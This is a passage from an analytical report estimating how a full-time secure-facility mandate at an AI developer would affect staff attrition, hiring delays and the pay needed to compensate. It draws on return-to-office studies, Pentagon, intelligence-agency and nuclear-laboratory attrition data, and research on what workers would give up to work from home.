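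Layoffs are a bigger problem for the 54-firm study, because a LinkedIn profile shows that someone left but usually not why, and many technology firms cut staff starting in late 2022. The comparison with the wider trend helps only if firms with mandates didn't lay off more people than other firms.

Profile data also contains errors. Some people never create a profile, and others take months to record a new job. Van Dijcke and colleagues point out that this matters little if the same errors occur at the comparison firms. But a mandate could prompt unhappy staff to update their profiles and start looking for other jobs, which would make departures show up sooner at firms with mandates.

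Firms also choose when to impose a mandate. One that is already losing people may call everyone back to try to fix the problem, and one that wants to shrink may welcome resignations. *Return-to-office mandates are associated with an exodus of high performers, research finds* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied that its five-day rule had this purpose. A firm that wants people to leave won't make many exceptions or counter-offers. An AI developer trying to keep its researchers would make both where it could, which is one reason the 14% may be too high for it.

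### From percentages to people

If a developer normally loses 10% of its staff a year, a 14% rise in that rate brings it to 11.4%. That is 1.4 percentage points more, or 14 more people leaving each year for every 1,000 staff. At a normal rate of 5% it would be 7 more people, and at 20% it would be 28. An estimate for an AI developer should include all three rates.

Slower hiring adds to the loss. If 100 people leave in a year and each post takes 51 days to fill, posts are empty for a total of 5,100 days. With 114 departures and 63 days, the total is 7,182. The extra 2,082 days are equal to nearly six posts being empty for a year, and more than half of them come from slower hiring rather than the 14 extra departures. If the developer also wanted to add 500 people that year, the 12-day delay would add another 6,000 days. These figures use the simplifying assumption that a post is empty only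 while it is advertised. Still, slower hiring could hurt a company that triples in a year more than the extra departures do.

The 14% is also an average over all staff at the 54 firms, including those whose working week didn't change. If a third of staff were already coming in often enough, the rise among the rest would have been about 21%. Nobody seems to have published the share who were. The calculations below apply the 14% only to staff who would lose home days, so they may be somewhat low.

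It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Van Dijcke and colleagues could follow the three companies for only one quarter after each mandate, and they suggest a mandate may cause a temporary spike in departures. If so, a developer that counts 14 extra departures every year would overstate the loss from the second year on.

### Why SpaceX is the closest case

A secure-site mandate requires full-time attendance from anyone whose protected work fills the week. Of the three companies, only SpaceX imposed a full-time on-site rule, which Elon Musk announced by email, effective immediately. SpaceX's present AI division wasn't part of the company then.

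SpaceX's shift towards junior titles was about two and a half times as large as Microsoft's. If departures grow in the same proportion, the 14% rise becomes 35%, or 35 extra departures per 1,000 staff if 10% would normally leave. That seems plausible, since staff in the Trip.com trial who had to come in every day quit about 50% more often than those who could work from home two days a week.

The scaling is still rough because it rests on 2,807 profiles from one company, and nobody has checked whether SpaceX's shift came from departures or from hiring more junior staff. The effect also doesn't rise steadily with the number of required office days, since Apple's one-day rule had about the same effect as Microsoft's half-week rule. Many SpaceX employees build rockets and presumably had to be on site anyway, which would make the effect on its office staff larger than the average. Data from SpaceX,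 like data from any return-to-office mandate, also can't show how many people would leave because of the secure room itself.

### What the newer mandates add

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin. In September 2025, Microsoft announced a stricter attendance rule in a memo to staff, *Flexible work update* (Coleman, 2025). People living near its headquarters would have to come in three days a week from February 2026. The company had laid off 9,000 people that July (TechCentral.ie, 2025), so any rise in departures would be hard to attribute to the rule. Windows Central's *Microsoft mandates return to office* quotes Coleman as saying the change was "not about reducing headcount" and notes that some roles, such as consultants and account managers, were exempt.

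In Microsoft's next published staff survey, the score for feeling energised and doing meaningful work rose three points to 79 (HR Grapevine, 2026), which is some evidence against a collapse in morale. But only 71% of staff answered, and anyone who had already quit over the rule couldn't take part. Instagram's five-day rule, in force since February 2026, would be a better test for AI developers, but Meta doesn't seem to have published departure figures for it.

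Surveys of what people say they would do are easier to find but much less useful. Rogelberg reports that the day after Amazon announced its five-day rule, more than 70% of 2,585 employees on the anonymous forum Blind said they would consider quitting. SHRM, the human resources association, cites a survey in which 53% of people who could work remotely said they would change jobs if forced into the office full-time. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Who "Controls" Where Work Shall be Done* (Smite, Moe and colleagues, 2025) cites an older survey in which 36% said they would look for another job but only 6% said they would quit. Even 6% is several times the 1.4 percentage points that the 54-firm study implies at a normal attrition rate of 10%.

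### If one developer acts alone, or all of them do

People who dislike a mandate need a better job to leave for, and in early 2022 they had plenty of choice. Anthony Nyberg, a management professor, told Thier that for a remote worker, changing jobs meant little more than "getting a new laptop shipped to you".

By 2023 the job market was weaker, and Van Dijcke and colleagues found no clear change in tenure or titles after mandates at Amazon and Google. More firms had mandates by then, and technology companies had laid off 167,000 people in the first quarter of the year, compared with 10,000 a year earlier. Amazon had cut 27,000 jobs and Google 12,000 in the months before their mandates. These results fit the idea that people stay when they have fewer alternatives, but the layoffs could also have hidden an effect of the mandates.

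Software companies still rarely require full-time office attendance. Smite and colleagues collected the attendance rules of 68 employers in 2024 and 2025 and found that 85% allowed hybrid work. Although 28% had changed their rules, mostly to require more office time, only four employers were returning to full-time attendance. Only three of the 68 were based in the United States, so these figures are a rough guide to the options open to a researcher in San Francisco.

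For that researcher, the rules at a handful of rival developers matter most. If all the large developers adopt a secure-site mandate together, researchers who want to leave can still go to start-ups, universities or jobs outside the protected area, and some could afford a year off. Fewer staff should then leave than if one developer acted alone, but some probably still would.

The table applies this to the earlier hypothetical developer with 1,000 covered staff, five days of protected work a week and a normal attrition rate of 10%. For hybrid staff, the assumed rise in departures is 35% if the developer acts alone and 7%, half the 54-firm average, if all its rivals follow. Neither study measured fully remote staff separately, so the figures for them are assumptions that, on top of normal attrition, half leave if the developer acts alone and a quarter leave if all its rivals follow.

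| Group | Staff | Extra departures in the first year if all rivals follow | Extra departures in the first year if the developer acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in five days | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 500 | 4 | 18 |
| Fully remote | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 | 68 |

The zeros leave out anyone who quits over the secure room rather than over losing days working from home. In both cases, most of the extra departures come from the 100 remote staff, for whom the evidence is weakest. A developer could improve the estimate more by asking those 100 people whether they would move than by refining the figure for everyone else. It could also keep some of them by giving them unprotected work or opening a second secure site near them.

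## Checking the estimate against defence and intelligence staff who could not telework

The departure rates estimated so far come from companies that called people back to ordinary offices. Cleared workers offer a rough check, because many of them kept working in secure rooms while people in similar jobs elsewhere worked from home. Their own rules changed little after 2020, but a contracting officer or programmer could now find much the same work with several home days a week. If only one developer adopted a secure-site mandate, it would face similar competition for staff, and its staff would also lose home days they already had.

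### What the Pentagon's personnel officials reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has collected the most evidence. For its January 2026 report, *Civilian Telework and Remote Work*, GAO interviewed telework managers and personnel officials from 19 Department of Defense components (its commands and agencies). Officials from some components said that morale and retention had dropped among staff who weren't eligible for telework, including those who did classified work. More than half of the components had lost people to employers that offered more flexibility. At one, attrition rose when staff began returning to their worksites after the pandemic, particularly in hard-to-fill jobs such as IT.

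GAO uses "some" to mean one to three of the 19 components and "more than half" to mean 10 to 13. The report of lower morale among people who can't telework, the finding closest to an AI developer's situation, therefore comes from three components at most. The more common complaint could cover people who already worked at home two days a week and left for a job that offered four. The true numbers could be higher, because the auditors didn't ask everyone the same questions and counted only what officials brought up themselves.

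The auditors also picked most of the components because they used telework heavily. On-site staff there see their colleagues' empty desks every day, so their resentment may be stronger than elsewhere. The sample includes almost no organisations where nearly everyone works in a secure room. Its only intelligence agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, was known for offering more telework than its peers.

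Nobody has checked these impressions against departure records. The department had never formally evaluated telework, and it didn't reliably know who was doing it. It reported 61,549 remote employees in May 2024 and 35,558 a month later. The second figure counted positions, and the department had approved only about 10,000 of the people in them for remote work. In February 2025, 15% of personnel records didn't show whether the employee could telework. These gaps make it hard to compare departures among people who could work at home with departures among people who couldn't.

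GAO's best-known figure is that civilians at the department worked 81% of their hours in person in 2024. The rules did not necessarily require this, since components had classed about two-thirds of positions as eligible for telework or remote work, though in some cases only for occasional use. The eligibility data also omit several intelligence agencies, so they don't show how many people worked in SCIFs.

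One component in the interviews advertised a hard-to-fill job locally and got 30 applicants, none of them qualified. When it made the job remote, it got 1,000. GAO doesn't report how many of them were qualified, and much of the increase probably came from advertising to the whole country instead of one commuting area. An AI developer in San Francisco that pays people to move already recruits nationally, so an on-site mandate should shrink its applicant pool by much less than this example suggests.

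### What intelligence officials said

In GovCon Wire's *IC Agencies Pushing Telework Expansion to Address Workforce Attrition*, Karen Mumford, head of contracting at the Defense Intelligence Agency, says her agency still allowed some telework but was "losing officers to government agencies that are doing full-time telework". At the same event, a contracts director from the National Reconnaissance Office said that most of the office's work had to stay in SCIFs and called this a big issue in the job market.

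Both officials managed contracting staff, who had unusually good alternatives. In GAO's 2024 data, contracting accounted for 11% of all telework hours at the Department of Defense, more than any other occupation. A contracting officer can leave a job in a SCIF and do nearly the same work from home for another agency, which most intelligence analysts can't. Mumford's experience may therefore be a better guide to an AI developer that acts alone than to the rest of her agency.

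General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in 2023 that retention remained a major challenge. According to Federal News Network's *Amid historic hiring surge, NSA considers hybrid, unclassified work options*, he was considering hybrid work and asking whether some tasks needed a SCIF. The NSA's recruitment page during his tenure advertised hybrid schedules and more part-time work. ClearanceJobs (2021) reported that, as early as May 2021, the acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau said the pandemic had given staff "different expectations of us".

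None of these officials gave a number, and people who run short-staffed agencies have reasons to emphasise the problem. Still, hybrid schedules are inconvenient for the NSA, which does most of its work in secure rooms, so it would have had little reason to offer them if it thought staff didn't care about them.

### Attrition before and after 2020

The NSA is the intelligence agency with the most published attrition figures, but they cover different groups:

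| Date | Group | Annual attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | All staff, voluntary departures only | Under 2% |
| Early 2017 | All staff | A little under 6% |
| January 2018 | Science, technology and mathematics staff | 5.6% |
| January 2018 | Hackers and staff of the round-the-clock watch centre | 8% to 9% |
| 2024 | All staff | Down by "more than a percent", level not given |

The first figure comes from Evan Rosenfield, a former intelligence official, in Defense One's *The NSA's Brain Drain Has a Silver Lining*. He says attrition then tripled within a year, but he may be comparing two different measures. An NSA spokesman quoted in The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017) described a steady rise since 2009. The Virginia Gazette (2018) limits the 8% to 9% rate to the two groups in the table, while Rosenfield applies it more widely.

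The NSA's attrition problem therefore began years before most office workers could work from home. People in the industry blamed a disruptive reorganisation and better offers from technology companies. After the pandemic, attrition seems to have fallen, though the telework explanation predicts a rise. ClearanceJobs (2024) reported that Christine Parker, a senior strategist at the agency, said its retention efforts had lowered attrition by more than a percent. If she meant percentage points, that is a large improvement on a rate of about 6%. But she didn't say when the fall began, and by 2024 the agency had loosened its schedules and the technology job market had cooled.

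Such figures are harder to interpret because retirements can raise total attrition even if nobody is unhappy with the working conditions. Nakasone expected to hire about half of the NSA's civilian workforce over five years, largely because people who had joined in the late 1980s were reaching retirement age.

ODNI's *Annual Demographic Report* for fiscal 2022 covers attrition across the intelligence agencies, but one of the six largest withheld about 86% of its attrition data for privacy reasons. ODNI also warns against comparing the results with earlier years because it had changed its methods.

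The report contains a hint, though a weak one because of the missing data, that a long-standing on-site rule reduces applications more than it increases departures. Women made up 40.8% of staff but only 37.5% of those who left, whereas in the study of 54 firms with return-to-office mandates, departures rose most among women. Most of the women in intelligence had never had home days to lose, and those who needed them may not have applied. ODNI found that women were underrepresented among applicants by more than ten percentage points, though intelligence work may put women off for many other reasons.

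A low attrition rate can also hide who is leaving, as it may have at Microsoft. In Just Security's *CIA Is Losing Its Best and Brightest*, a former officer recalls that the agency's chief operating officer pointed to its consistently low attrition but admitted that the figures didn't show who was leaving.

Better data probably exist. A law passed in December 2020, 50 U.S.C. § 3334h, requires every intelligence agency to collect attrition data and the Director of National Intelligence to report on it each year. The law also covers candidates who withdraw after accepting a conditional offer, and their reasons. Nobody seems to have published these reports in a form outsiders could use.

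### Satisfied staff in windowless rooms

Survey scores are the best evidence that on-site rules don't make people miserable. Partnership for Public Service's *Intelligence Community* ranks the intelligence agencies, where many staff spend their days without a phone or a window, fourth among 18 large federal employers. The ranking tracks changes since 2023. Its score combines three questions, about job satisfaction, satisfaction with the organisation and whether staff would recommend it, and gives more weight to answers that better predict whether people intend to stay.

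Selection explains some of this, since people who can't stand such rooms rarely apply and those who quit don't answer the next survey. Staff may also care enough about the mission to put up with them, and an AI developer might be able to count on a similar sense of purpose. A ranking is also only relative, so an agency can stay fourth while its score falls.

Differences in jobs could easily explain why full-time teleworkers have higher government-wide scores than on-site staff. In the 2023 survey, full-time teleworkers scored 74.6, headquarters staff 69.2 and field-office staff 61.7, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The two on-site groups differed by 7.5 points, more than the 5.4 points between teleworkers and headquarters staff.

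The change over time is a little more informative. The government-wide score fell by 4.5 points to 64.5 in 2021, when many agencies were announcing their return-to-office plans. Federal News Network's *Return-to-office plans a major cause for decline* reports that the Partnership for Public Service largely blamed those plans, while the agency that ran the survey also pointed to its late and shortened schedule. Together with the intelligence agencies' good ranking, this suggests that people mind losing days at home more than never having had them. If so, the government's experience is less reassuring for an AI developer than it looks.

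### The nuclear weapons laboratories

Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the three national laboratories that design and engineer US nuclear weapons, resemble an AI developer more than most agencies do. They employ scientists and engineers whom technology companies want to hire, and much of their work is classified. Contractors run them, so their pay is less rigid than the civil service's, although they can't offer stock options.

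GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) gives annual attrition for six weapons sites, which include factories and laboratories. It numbers the sites instead of naming them, so readers can't tell which are laboratories. The averages below weight each site equally.

| Fiscal year | Lowest site | Average of six sites | Highest site | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.5% | 7.6% | 11.2% | 6.7% |
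| 2019 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| 2020 | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| 2021 | 5.6% | 7.3% | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 9.0% | 10.6% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| 2023 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

Between 2019 and 2022, attrition rose by 2.9 percentage points at the weapons sites and by 1.4 points across the government, where many more people could work at home. The difference is 1.5 points, or about 2 points if the weapons sites are compared with the Department of Energy instead.

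That difference probably reflects more than having to work on site. Representatives of all six contractors told GAO that they struggled to compete on pay and benefits, while only two mentioned the lack of remote work. Technology companies were also hiring heavily in 2022, and they presumably wanted weapons engineers more than they wanted the average federal employee. The difference is between a fifth and a quarter of the sites' 2019 rate. That falls between the average 14% rise at firms with return-to-office mandates and the 35% assumed for a developer that acts alone, but the match may well be a coincidence.

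The spike was also short. By 2023, attrition was lower than in 2019 both at the sites and across the government, although hybrid work was still common elsewhere. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the sites, allowed a mid-year pay adjustment in 2022, and its officials credited this with reducing departures. Attrition also fell in government and industry generally, so it isn't clear how much the pay adjustment contributed. Even in these years, the sites that tracked staffing stayed at about 93% of planned levels or higher.

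The laboratories' directors gave a similarly mixed account at a conference in early 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Post COVID, recruiting okay, retention still challenging at nuke labs, directors say* (2024). Livermore's Kimberly Budil said hybrid work was hard to arrange in classified programmes, though many people entering the job market now expected it. She also mentioned the cost of living in California and said a cooler technology market had helped. Sandia's James Peery attributed attrition in Albuquerque to schools, crime and health care. He said a disproportionate number of people left after three to seven years, which is expensive because new hires take a long time to become fully useful.

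Sandia isn't an on-site-only employer either. It expected more than 4,000 of its Albuquerque staff to telecommute after the pandemic, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Strategic Planning and Change Management for the Move to Hybrid Work*. It has since opened three secure hubs where remote staff and travellers can do classified work, according to its *Classified off-site hubs solidify Labs’ commitment to hybrid work*. The hubs resemble the second secure site that an AI developer could open near its remote researchers. They also mean that Sandia's attrition reflects a mix of working patterns.

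*2021-2022 Remote Work Study Final Results*, by Hammer, Abel and Joiner, examined how remote work affected hiring, retention and careers at Sandia National Laboratories. The study found that a remote job drew significantly more qualified candidates than an identical on-site one, according to the laboratory's *Sandia leans into a hybrid work model*. This is a fairer comparison than the Pentagon's jump from 30 applicants to 1,000, because it uses the same job and counts only qualified candidates. Some of the gain must still come from reaching candidates who live elsewhere.

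The staff most like AI researchers are probably those in Sandia's Center for Computing Research. A nine-person team there surveyed its colleagues about hybrid work in 2023, but *Towards a More Effective Hybrid Workforce Culture* reports only 15 responses. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of departures between scientists at the same laboratory who do classified work and those who don't, but none of the three laboratories seems to have published one.

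### Why the figures from 2025 on are hard to use

In January 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to bring staff back to the office full-time. The Department of Defense gave its senior executives a week to return, other senior staff three weeks and everyone else up to four months. GAO reports that all but 62,000 of the department's 780,000 civilian employees had returned by the end of July. Most of those who had not were people with deferred resignations, military spouses and others with exemptions. About 17,000 worked elsewhere because of a disability or medical condition.

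Staff in secure rooms (SCIFs) had few telework days to lose, so they could have served as a comparison group for colleagues who did lose them. But the order also closed off many of the flexible federal jobs that SCIF staff had been leaving for, which should have made them more likely to stay.

But the government was also trying to shrink its workforce at the time. Under the deferred resignation scheme, people agreed to leave early in exchange for pay until a set date. A separate GAO report on workforce cuts says the Department of Defense approved about 53,200 applications. That is nearly 7% of its civilian staff, about the share the government normally loses in a year. If the return to the office raised a normal attrition rate of 6.5% by 14%, the department would have lost about 7,000 more people, and the deferred resignations would easily hide a change of that size. Someone who hated the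 new commute could also take the offer, so even separating ordinary from deferred resignations wouldn't show why people left.

Intelligence agencies made the same offers. The NSA lost about 2,000 people in 2025 through dismissals, deferred resignations and other departures, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). It had about 39,000 civilian and military staff the year before. In Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength*, a person familiar with the agency blames low morale on the loss of its director and then of some of its most talented leaders. The article also describes programme cuts, deferred resignation offers and furloughs during a government shutdown, but it doesn't mention telework. Some former staff struggled to find work because the job market was crowded and their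 specialised skills didn't match what companies wanted. Staff who see this may stay in jobs they would otherwise leave.

The cuts continued into 2026. GAO found that 28 of 40 defence components had planned civilian reductions for that fiscal year, compared with 13 for 2025. Survey scores won't supply the missing evidence, because the Partnership for Public Service warns that its 2025 survey isn't directly comparable with the earlier federal one.

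The department identified about 20,000 civilians who worked remotely from beyond commuting distance, and it estimated what moving them would cost. The numbers who moved, resigned or got an exemption would be a better guide to how many of the hypothetical developer's 100 fully remote staff would leave than the assumed quarter to a half. The department doesn't seem to have published those numbers.

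### A direction but no rate

Secure sites probably lose some staff, and more applicants than staff, when other employers offer home working. Pentagon personnel officials, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two of the weapons contractors all described such losses, and Sandia's comparison of job adverts is consistent with this. But the weapons sites' recovery in 2023 and the NSA's lower attrition suggest that better pay, flexible schedules or a weaker job market can outweigh the effect on departures.

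To turn this into a rate, an agency would need to track attrition in two similar groups. Suppose it has IT specialists of the same grade in a SCIF and in an unclassified office that began letting staff work from home three days a week in 2020. If annual attrition rose from 6% before the change to 9% afterwards in the SCIF, and from 6% to 8% in the office, the difference in flexibility would account for one percentage point, provided nothing else, such as a sudden demand for people with clearances, had affected the two groups differently. Intelligence agencies may already have the records for this comparison, but the Department of Defense would first have to fill the gaps in its records.

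Even a clean result would measure how people react when others gain days working from home. Staff at AI developers would be losing their own, so their reaction could well be stronger. The company studies are therefore still the better source of numbers on departures, and the government's experience gives no reason to adjust the assumed rises of 7% and 35%.

Before adopting a mandate, a developer could collect its own evidence on how it would affect hiring. Like Sandia, it could compare two versions of the same job, with and without a requirement to work full-time in a secure site, and count the qualified applicants for each. It would have to offer both versions honestly, and for a rare specialism it might get too few applicants to learn much.

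## Putting a price on lost flexibility

A developer could try to keep its staff by paying them for the work-from-home days they lose. To work out how much, it has to distinguish workers' willingness to pay from the wage premium. Willingness to pay is the share of pay a worker would give up for a job feature such as work from home. A wage premium is the extra pay an employer actually gives for a job without that feature. One study of US technology workers estimates their willingness to pay at about a quarter of total pay but finds no premium for working on site.

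### How economists measure it

The simplest method is to ask people what pay cut they would accept to work from home. Barrero, Bloom and Davis found an average of 7% in the US for two or three home days a week (cited in Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia, *Home Sweet Home*, 2025). *Working from Home Around the World* (Aksoy, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2022) found an average of 5% across 27 countries, with higher values among women, parents and people with long commutes. Because the pay cut is hypothetical, people may not think hard about their answers. Some may also name a low figure in case employers use the answers to justify cutting pay.

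In a choice experiment, people choose between two jobs, and the researchers vary the pay gap at random. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, built such an experiment into the application form for a real call-centre job. About 7,000 applicants each chose between a nine-to-five on-site job and an alternative, which for some was the option to work from home. If half of them still choose the home job when it pays 8% less, the typical applicant values working from home at 8% of pay. The average value was roughly 8%, and a similar exercise in a national survey gave 10.0%. Mas and Pallais also included choices with an obviously worse option, found that about a quarter of applicants weren't paying attention, and corrected for this.

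Choice experiments in Europe have given similar or lower figures. *Mismatch in Preferences for Working from Home* (Lewandowski, Lipowska and Smoter, 2022) found an average of 3.2% among 10,000 Polish workers, who preferred two or three days at home to five. *Job Ads as Signals* (Adrjan, Balgová and colleagues, 2026) found 8.2% for hybrid work and 12.4% for working fully at home in Germany.

Cullen and colleagues instead looked at which job offers people received and which they accepted. These choices had real consequences, but the researchers couldn't control which offers were remote. If better employers also offer more home working, the estimate of its value will be too high.

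| Study | People | Method | Value of home working, share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Polish workers | Choice experiment | 3.2% |
| Aksoy and colleagues | Workers in 27 countries | Question | 5% |
| Barrero, Bloom and Davis | US workers | Question | 7% |
| Mas and Pallais | US call-centre applicants | Choice experiment | 8% |
| Adrjan and colleagues | German workers | Choice experiment | 8.2% (hybrid) |
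| Mas and Pallais | US national survey | Choice experiment | 10.0% |
| Cullen and colleagues | US technology workers | Real job offers | 25.6% |

### From job offers to 25.6%

The last study is the most relevant here because its subjects most resemble an AI developer's staff. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,396 people with the pay website levels.fyi between May 2023 and December 2024. On average, they were 32 years old and had 2.4 job options, counting their current job if they had one. The average offer was worth $239,000 a year, nearly a quarter of it in equity. Only 18.3% of the offers were for fully on-site work.

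The researchers used a conditional logit model, which estimates how strongly each feature of an option affects the chance that someone chooses it. In its simplest version, each option has a score:

score = *β* × ln(pay) + *γ* × remote

Here "remote" is 1 if the job allows any work from home and 0 otherwise. The chance that a person chooses an option is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of *e* to the power of each available option's score. The values that best fit the actual choices were 1.239 for *β* and 0.367 for *γ*.

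To turn these into money, let *s* be the pay cut at which a remote job is exactly as attractive as an on-site job paying *w*:

*β* ln(*w*) = *β* ln(*w*(1 − *s*)) + *γ*

Solving for *s* gives *s* = 1 − *e*^(−*γ*/*β*). The ratio *γ*/*β* is 0.367 / 1.239 = 0.296, so *s* is 25.6%. A hybrid or remote offer of about $178,000 would be as attractive as an on-site offer of $239,000.

A developer that takes away home days has to convert the pay cut workers would accept for those days into the raise they would need to give them up. Someone who earns $178,000 in a hybrid job would need $239,000 to be equally happy on site, a raise of 34%. At the lower percentages in the table, the cut and the equivalent raise are nearly the same, but at 25.6% the difference is too large to ignore.

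The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 40.7%. It stayed between about 24% and 30% when controls were added for employer ratings, benefits, location and the most common employers. In a version that separated partly remote from fully remote jobs, the coefficients imply values of 26% and 29% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the value therefore seems to come from having some days at home, which is a problem for a developer whose hybrid staff would lose all of theirs.

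People with at least six years' experience seemed to value remote work much more than those with less, but the difference could be due to chance.

Cullen and colleagues refer to over 3,000 employees in the abstract of the published article. This figure probably comes from the same test as the working paper, not a second, larger one. The working paper's 1,396 people had a total of 3,351 options, so the abstract may be counting options. It may also include people whom the working paper left out because they had only one option. UCLA Anderson Review's *Tech Workers Take Much Lower Pay to Ditch the Office*, which describes the published article, gives 1,396, and the estimate is still about 25%.

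### Is a quarter of pay too high?

Part of the gap between 25.6% and the other estimates comes from who was in the sample. In a large US survey that asks people directly what pay cut they would accept, Cullen and colleagues found an average of 7.0% overall and 15.8% among people in IT who earned more than $150,000. That difference accounts for nearly half of the gap. Chance could explain the rest, because 15.8% is inside the confidence interval of the job-offer study.

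Cullen and colleagues think hypothetical questions make people understate how much they value remote work. Mas and Pallais's call-centre study gives some reason to doubt this. When they weighted their national survey to match the applicants' commutes, people valued remote work at 8.4% of pay in the hypothetical choices, compared with 7.8% in the choices on the job application.

The job-offer model also implies that pay has a surprisingly weak effect on which offer engineers choose. If two on-site offers differ only in that one pays twice as much, the model's coefficients give the better-paid offer just a 70% chance of being chosen. Few engineers would turn down double the pay for an identical job. More likely, the better-paid offers had drawbacks that the data missed, such as longer hours or a duller product. This would make *β* too low and, because *β* is the denominator of the ratio, the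 estimated value of remote work too high. Controlling for other job features doesn't remove this problem, since *β* fell slightly when the researchers added those controls.

Adrjan and colleagues found a different reason to be careful with estimates of willingness to pay. They included a German public transport pass, which anyone can buy for €63 a month, among the perks in their choice experiment. Even workers who knew the price chose as if the pass were worth about twice what it cost, after allowing for tax. A second experiment may explain this result. It found that listing a perk changed what people believed about the rest of the job. An advert that offered home working, for example, made them expect a pleasant atmosphere, flatter hierarchies and less stress. Estimates of willingness to pay for a perk may therefore include the value of the nicer employer that people infer from it. Adrjan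 and colleagues think this affects real job choices too, because applicants never know everything about a job.

An applicant who sees "on site five days a week" in an advert may well assume that the rest of the job is bad too. Existing staff already know what their employer is like, so a secure-site mandate should change their beliefs less, and 25.6% is probably too high for them.

For hybrid technology staff, 15.8% seems a sensible middle value, with a range of 7% to 25.6%. Commuting time could raise or lower it. In the national survey by Mas and Pallais, the value of home working was about 7% when the job was 10 or 20 minutes away, 12.0% at 30 minutes and 15.0% at 40.

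### The missing on-site premium

Cullen and colleagues found that remote workers earned 1.1% more than on-site workers at the same company with the same job title, location and level of experience. They used salaries that people had submitted to levels.fyi, and compared staff within 4,352 groups that each contained both remote and on-site workers. They were testing whether on-site jobs pay much more, as they should if technology workers would give up a quarter of their pay to work from home.

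One explanation is that employers don't yet know how much workers value flexibility. *Do Firms Know What Workers Want?* (Cordes and Müller, 2026) surveyed firms and workers in Germany and found that firms underestimated how much workers valued every perk in the study. Managers cared less about the perks than workers did and assumed their staff felt the same. In a December 2025 Hoover Institution podcast, the economist Nicholas Bloom said that workers in this study valued home working at 6% to 8% of pay, while managers guessed 1% or 2%. But in Poland, Lewandowski and colleagues found that employers expected remote workers to accept a 21.0% pay cut, far more than the workers would give up.

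Employers might also avoid paying people differently for the same job because it looks unfair or carries legal risk. Cullen and colleagues consider this unlikely because pay varied a lot within their groups. That isn't conclusive, since a manager may be comfortable paying more for better work but not for working on site. The premium for on-site work could also disappear if employers thought remote staff were more productive, but then they would have little reason to keep offering on-site jobs.

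The comparison also can't detect a company that requires everyone to come in and pays them all more than its rivals do, because each group came from a single company. It may also count as on-site workers some people who could work from home but prefer the office. An employer doesn't need to pay those people extra to come in, but an AI developer's mandate would also apply to people who would rather work from home.

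### Who takes the on-site jobs

Sorting could hide a premium in two ways. Employers may offer remote work to the people they most want to hire, who would be well paid anywhere. And people who don't mind commuting may take the on-site jobs, so employers can fill them without paying more.

There is good evidence that better-paid people get the remote jobs. *The Work-from-home Wage Premium* (Li, Sauvagnat and Schmitz, 2026) found that people in France who worked from home earned 12% more per hour than on-site workers in the same occupation, industry and area. Differences between the workers and firms explained about half of this premium. Most of the remaining 6% arose because the home workers had already earned more before the pandemic. To adjust for this, Jacob Sano compared people in US data who had similar earnings in 2019. According to the Hoover Institution podcast, he found that those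 who worked mostly from home gave up 2% or 3% of their pay. CEDA's *Australians Are Taking a Pay Cut to Work from Home* puts the pay cut at nearly 6% in Australia.

This kind of sorting can't explain the whole puzzle, though. For sorting to hide a 25% discount, remote workers in the levels.fyi data would have to be worth about 36% more than on-site colleagues with the same title and experience, but the French figures suggest a difference of a few per cent.

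Sorting by preference could have a larger effect. About 20% of applicants in the call-centre experiment chose the on-site job even when both jobs paid the same. In the national survey, Mas and Pallais found that people who already had a formal home-working arrangement valued it at 18.7% of pay, compared with 8.6% for everyone else. Some of that difference may come from people growing attached to what they have.

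The premium depends on the last person an employer has to persuade, as an invented group of 1,000 engineers shows:

| Rise needed to accept an on-site job | Engineers | Engineers who would accept at this rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 300 | 500 |
| 30% | 300 | 800 |
| 65% | 200 | 1,000 |

The average engineer needs a 25% raise to accept on-site-only work. But if the market has only 180 on-site jobs, engineers who don't mind working on-site can fill them all, and the premium is zero. The premium is 10% with 400 on-site jobs and 30% with 600.

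The data conflict on which case is realistic. Only 18.3% of the job offers in Cullen and colleagues' survey were on-site, which would fit a premium of zero. But the finding of no premium comes from their salary data, where about 57% of positions were on-site. Sorting by preference could explain that finding only if more than half of technology workers were nearly indifferent to working from home, or if many of the on-site staff were there by choice.

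Sorting makes a mandate more expensive for an AI developer at first than later. The employees covered on the first day chose jobs that let them work from home some days, so the developer can't assume they are the researchers who mind the mandate least. As they leave, the developer can replace them with people who like working in the office. A single developer can seek out such people because it needs only a small share of the available researchers. If every large developer adopts a mandate, they will compete for the same people, although researchers who dislike the mandate will also have fewer other places to work.

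### Pay for work that has to happen in a SCIF

Employers may pay cleared workers extra because few people have a clearance and getting one takes time, or because the work has to be done in a particular room. A simple comparison with salaries for other jobs can't separate this second amount, the on-site premium, from the first. An AI developer that does its own vetting would need to match only the on-site premium, unless few candidates could pass the vetting.

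An employer could separate the pay premium for a clearance from the premium for full-time on-site work by comparing three similar jobs. Suppose a programmer without a clearance earns $150,000 in a hybrid job, a cleared programmer with mostly unclassified work and the same home days earns $165,000, and a cleared programmer who spends all week in a SCIF earns $173,000. The clearance then adds 10% to pay, and full-time presence adds about 5% more. That 5% would cover the loss of phones and internet access as well as home days. It would also understate what most people would want for such a job, because those who hate secure rooms tend not to apply.

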